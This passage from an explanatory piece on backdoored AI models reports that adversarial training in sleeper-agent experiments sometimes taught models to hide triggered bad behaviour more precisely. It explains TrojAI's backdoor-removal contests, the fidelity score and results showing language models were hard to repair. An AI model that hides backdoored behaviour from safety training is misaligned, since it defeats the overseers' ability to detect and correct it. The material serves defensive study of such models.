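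Ordinary safety training is less dependable. In the original sleeper-agent experiments, adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely. This made the bad behaviour harder to see but did not remove it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports better results from a specialized form of adversarial training that does not require knowing the trigger, but cautions that success on the tested models does not prove that others are clean.

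TrojAI added contests in removal during its final year. Its score, called fidelity, rewards a method for weakening the backdoor and for preserving normal performance:

fidelity = (fall in attack success rate ÷ original attack success rate) × (accuracy afterwards ÷ original accuracy)

If a method cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, it removes 80% of the attack's success and keeps 90% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For clean models, fidelity is just the fraction of accuracy kept.

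One method corrects a model's intermediate values as the model runs, using a network trained on 288 classifiers, half of them with backdoors. On image classifiers, its fidelity was at least 0.94, compared with 0.52 for removing some of the weights.

Language models were much harder to repair. In results from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time on the models it had treated. Another entry cut that rate to 41%, the lowest in the contest, but the models it treated scored 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing.
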